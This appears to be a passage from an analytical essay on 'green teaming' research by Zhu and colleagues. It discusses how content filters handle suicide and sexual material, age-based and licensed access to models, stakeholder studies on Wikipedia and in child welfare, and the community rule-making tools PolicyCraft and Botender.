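These cases justify a strict default for instructions about suicide, because a wrongly allowed answer can kill someone, while a wrongly blocked trainer loses only an exercise. They do not justify the same default for every mention of suicide, let alone for erotic poetry. Even the Raines asked for something fairly narrow. They wanted the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages and refuse questions about methods of self-harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). A virtual patient could still talk about despair,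 and even admit to having a plan, without giving any usable detail. The prototype's crisis character went further, and it is hard to see why a trainee would need that.

The distinction also fails when the harm falls on someone other than the user. When a man makes a sexual image of a former partner, only he has sought it. Kirk and colleagues, whose framework Stapleton and colleagues borrowed, had already counted the people a text describes among those it can hurt. Taylor and colleagues recognise the problem and want policies against non-consensual intimate images alongside the choice to opt in. That seems right, because users who agree to see explicit pictures cannot consent for the person depicted. The drag images are a milder case of the same conflict, and the public interest in mocking politicians counts for much more there.

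### Access for known users and known purposes

A company can judge a request by more than its wording if it finds out something about the user or offers the model through a product with a single purpose.

OpenAI chose to vary its rules by age. In September 2025, its chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. It would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing. The company would estimate age from how a person used ChatGPT, apply the under-18 rules if in doubt, and ask for identification in some cases or countries. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and then the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. The following month, OpenAI told Fortune that adults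 would be able to prove their age to unlock adult capabilities.

This is close to the opt-in that Taylor and colleagues proposed, but with a condition. It also gives the company an estimate of the user's age, which a request can't reliably supply. If the estimate is right, a 16-year-old can no longer get around a block on discussing suicide by calling the conversation fiction.

But the estimate may be wrong. Tech Policy Press asked how parents or teenagers could contest a mistake, and noted that Google was testing a similar system in the United States, using signals such as search history and the videos a person watches. Users also lose some privacy, as Altman acknowledged. Some queer artists may not want a company to connect their erotic work with their legal name.

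Age is also a poor guide to purpose. An age check would block a 17-year-old learning to support classmates but admit an adult in crisis. It also would not have protected the California man with bipolar disorder who, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

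A dedicated product suits the virtual patient better. A training organisation could enrol its own trainees, set the character they talk to, leave out details they do not need and have a supervisor on hand. The AI company would assess the purpose once, when it agreed to supply the model, rather than guess it in every conversation. This is essentially the licensed version that Stapleton and colleagues suggested, and it addresses the objection about suicide much better than a loose filter does.

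Licensing particular uses would do less for the people Stapleton and colleagues most wanted to help. A hospital or university can negotiate with OpenAI, but a couple running a satirical Instagram account or someone designing alone from their own experience of suicidal thoughts probably can't. A company can also license only the uses it has heard of. Stapleton and colleagues wanted designers to be able to find others, which is hard if designers need permission first.

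## How does green teaming fit Zhu's work with stakeholders?

If a company licenses only some uses of its model, someone has to choose those uses. Much of Zhu's other research is about who should take part in such decisions.

On her website, Zhu says her research combines "two hats". As an AI designer she builds applications, and as a social scientist she studies how people behave around AI, including when they choose not to use it. The green teaming paper required both kinds of work, because Zhu and her colleagues built two tools and then used the obstacles they met to criticise the models.

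In an interview with CMU UXA, a user-experience group at Carnegie Mellon, Zhu said that it was hard to generalise about how AI affects society. She would first ask "what this particular AI is doing in a particular context". For a programming assistant, she would look at its effects on programmers and their companies. This is similar to the argument from context, but applied to a whole system instead of a piece of content. She also wanted to find ways to involve the people AI affects in designing and evaluating it. The green teaming paper did this much less than her other projects.

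### Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design

In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), Zhu, Yu and colleagues proposed a five-step method for involving stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, runs or is affected by an AI system. They tried it on Wikipedia, where volunteers interested in the same subject form groups called WikiProjects. Many of these groups were short of members, so the team built a program that suggested editors for the organisers to invite.

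The first step was to find out what stakeholders wanted. Fifty-nine members of 17 WikiProjects joined a discussion about recruitment. Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, but Wikipedia as a whole was losing new editors and needed to keep them. Organisers also wanted to choose whom to invite, and one objected to a program that would "coldly spam invites".

In the second step, the team turned these preferences into a design. It dropped anything that a group of stakeholders strongly opposed, so the program made suggestions and the organisers sent the invitations. Where people merely had different preferences, the team offered several options. It built four ways of matching editors to projects, and ranked beginners separately so that experienced editors would not crowd them out.

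For the third step, agreeing how to work with the community, the researchers published their plan on Wikipedia's forums and let organisers sign up. The fourth step was to release the program and revise it. Organisers soon noticed that it recommended some people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism, so the team added a check for this.

Finally, the researchers evaluated whether people accepted the program, whether its suggestions were good and what effect it had. Over six months, 16 organisers received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited 34% of the experienced editors and 32% of the beginners, so the separate rankings seem to have worked. But only the experienced editors were more active afterwards than similar editors who weren't invited. Their edits to the project's articles fell by 19% over the two weeks studied, compared with 62% for the uninvited group.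 The invitations may not have caused this difference, since organisers could have picked the people most likely to stay. Beginners showed no detectable benefit, although keeping them was what Wikipedia most needed. The team had balanced people's wishes in the design, but it learned that the results were uneven only by measuring them.

### Asking whether to use a system at all

The people in the Wikipedia study broadly agreed that recruiting editors was worthwhile. Stapleton and Zhu later studied systems that many of the people affected did not want. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines models that use government records to estimate the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect. American child welfare agencies use these models mostly to help decide which families to investigate.

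The researchers held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents who had been through the system. Each workshop began with a short explanation of the models. Participants then talked for an hour before writing down at least four ideas for changing the models or child welfare itself. Two workshops were for parents only, to reduce the risk of conflict with people who had more power. The team worked independently of the agencies, so it could ask whether they should use the models at all.

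Most participants opposed the current models. Of the 32 who answered a survey question about whether the models would improve outcomes, 19 disagreed, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Parents and workers feared that the models would increase surveillance of poor and Black families. Several wanted to use the data to judge the agencies instead. The head of a private agency said that a family's six past cases showed that the system had failed to help it six times, and showed nothing about the family itself. Others suggested a tool to show teachers, and others who must report suspected abuse, when a report was unnecessary. Some preferred remedies without AI, such as smaller caseloads or money for families.

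The participants did not agree about everything. A few thought the models might reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way. Two wanted to abolish the child welfare system but keep the models, while one parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the models. The sample also left out some important views, as it included few former foster children and nobody under 18. Thirteen people came through a contact at a parents' organisation. The workshops are therefore good evidence of objections that a design team might miss, but weaker evidence of how common those objections are. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use the models at all. The workshops can't support that conclusion, because nobody tested whether the alternatives would protect children better.

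### Where green teaming departs from this work

The green teaming paper is also concerned with who benefits, who is harmed and who gets to design. Zhu and colleagues use a model's refusals to judge its maker's values, much as the parents wanted to use the data to judge the agencies. In both projects the researchers stayed outside the institution they were criticising, which left them free to question its basic assumptions but gave them little power to change anything. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues admitted that the agencies had no reason to listen to them, and OpenAI had no reason to listen to a green team either.

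But Stapleton and colleagues recruited no participants for the 2023 paper, relying on their own experience and one outside example. They did not consult the people looser filters might harm, such as teenagers at risk of suicide or people who appear in fake images. This would matter less if they had only described a prototype, but they also recommended loose filters for general models, which would affect everyone who uses those models and some people who do not.

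One reply is that Stapleton, the lead author, belongs to the group the first case was meant to serve. This answers the objection that outsiders designed the virtual patient, but it is a weak reply on general filters, because an adult researcher building a training tool cannot speak for a teenager alone with a chatbot. The parents in the child welfare workshops had been through the same kind of system, yet they disagreed about what should replace it. The paper's recommendation for general models needs a study of every group affected, though a short position paper does not have to include that study itself.

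A person can also do green teaming alone. On Wikipedia, organisers could object to a design before the researchers built it. When someone uses a workaround, nobody else gets that chance, although a workaround may be the only option if a company will not negotiate.

### Letting communities write the rules

Zhu and Kenneth Holstein were the joint senior authors of two later papers on how a group can negotiate its own rules. The first, *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), describes a website where people argue about a rule by discussing concrete cases. Someone who dislikes a rule adds a case and labels it as allowed, forbidden or unclear under the rule as written. People then vote on whether the case *should* be allowed, regardless of the rule. If the majority disagrees with the label, the site suggests changing the rule. If most people are unsure, it suggests no change, because they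 need to discuss the case first. Keeping the label separate from the vote helps people see whether they disagree about the wording or about what should happen.

The researchers tested PolicyCraft with 68 students in two university courses, who spent three days writing rules for using generative AI in their coursework. About half of each class used a version without the tools for cases. In the first class, 14 of the 19 rules written with the full version won majority support, compared with 7 of 31 in the other group. In the second class, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19, so the full version's advantage there came mostly from producing fewer rules that failed to win a majority.

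The team also measured how divided the votes on each rule were, using

division = −(*u* log₂ *u* + *d* log₂ *d*)

where *u* and *d* are the shares of votes for and against. The result is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. The full version averaged 0.47 against 0.64 in the first class, and 0.27 against 0.50 in the second. A rule that everybody rejects also scores 0, so this measures agreement and not approval. With only one group using each version in each class, some of the difference may also come from who was in the groups. Students from outside the courses did not rate either set of rules significantly higher. Some found the PolicyCraft rules clearer about what was allowed, while others found them too detailed to keep track of.

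*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots in communities on Discord, a chat platform. Members write an instruction that says when the bot should act and what it should do. A language model then looks for words that are ambiguous, too narrow or could harm the community, and writes test messages that might expose the problem. Members see how the bot would reply and vote on the replies. By default, a change needs three votes in favour to go live. In one of the paper's examples, a list of banned words can block legitimate uses of those words and miss other ways of saying the same thing. Green teaming raises the same concern about filters, and Botender lets people test for it before they adopt a rule.

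In an online experiment, 90 people compared these cases with ordinary test cases. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions, though ratings of individual cases differed little. The researchers then gave Botender for five days to 31 people on six Discord servers, who made 137 proposals and put 69 tasks into use, from answering questions about hackathons to calming angry members in the voice of an old-time cowboy. In one group, members became reluctant to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing it dismiss people's feelings.

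All but one of the participants wanted to keep using Botender. But the researchers paid them and required a minimum amount of activity, so the number of proposals is weak evidence of how much an ordinary community would do. Only six of the largest server's 429 members took part. Most of the tasks were also far less risky than a conversation about suicide.

### How a group might settle a disputed filter rule

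This example, including its votes, is invented. A crisis-support charity has a chatbot with the rule "Do not discuss suicide." Twenty people meet to reconsider the rule, including trainers, trainees, people who have had suicidal thoughts and bereaved relatives. They vote on four cases that the current rule forbids.

| Case | Should the chatbot allow it? | What the vote suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An enrolled trainee talks to a character who sometimes wishes to be dead | 16 yes, 2 no, 2 unsure | Change the rule |
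| The character admits to having a plan but gives no details | 13 yes, 5 no, 2 unsure | Change the rule |
| The trainee asks the character to describe a method | 1 yes, 18 no, 1 unsure | Keep the ban |
| A member of the public asks for the same character, for a story | 4 yes, 5 no, 11 unsure | Discuss further |

The group lets enrolled trainees practise with a character who has suicidal thoughts or a plan, but still forbids any description of methods. The old rule continues to apply to the public while the group discusses the last case. A program like Botender then generates a case in which a trainee says, halfway through the exercise, that they now feel this way themselves. The new rule would let the role play continue, so the group adds an instruction to stop it and alert a supervisor.

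This is a better rule than the original, and it does not require anyone to trick the chatbot. But suppose the five people who voted against the second case had all lost a relative to suicide or attempted it themselves. A simple majority would have overruled the people who knew most about the danger. PolicyCraft shows the reasons people give for their votes, which would help the others understand the objection. The group would still have to decide how much weight to give it. Zhu and colleagues had listed this as an unsolved problem in 2018, when they asked how to combine the views of people whose values conflict.

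The charity may also lack the power to carry out its decision. Botender runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a community can add its own restrictions but cannot remove OpenAI's. OpenAI would have to agree to loosen them, perhaps through the kind of licence that Stapleton and colleagues proposed.

### People who do not want access

A vote on how a model should behave also leaves out people who do not want the model at all. Zhu's website lists a 2026 study of queer artists who refuse and resist generative AI, with a title that begins "I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender". Loosening the filter on a model's output does not address that objection, which is about what goes into the model. An artist with this objection may want protection from the model much more than access to it.

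Opting in to less moderation could be an improvement for the queer artists in the *Un-Straightening* workshops, who did use the models. Artists who refuse to use the models may share their identity and profession, but could find the change irrelevant, or even unwelcome if it made the models more useful for imitating their work. A company that consulted only its existing users would be unlikely to hear from these artists. The child welfare workshops avoided this problem by letting participants reject the technology before asking them to improve it.
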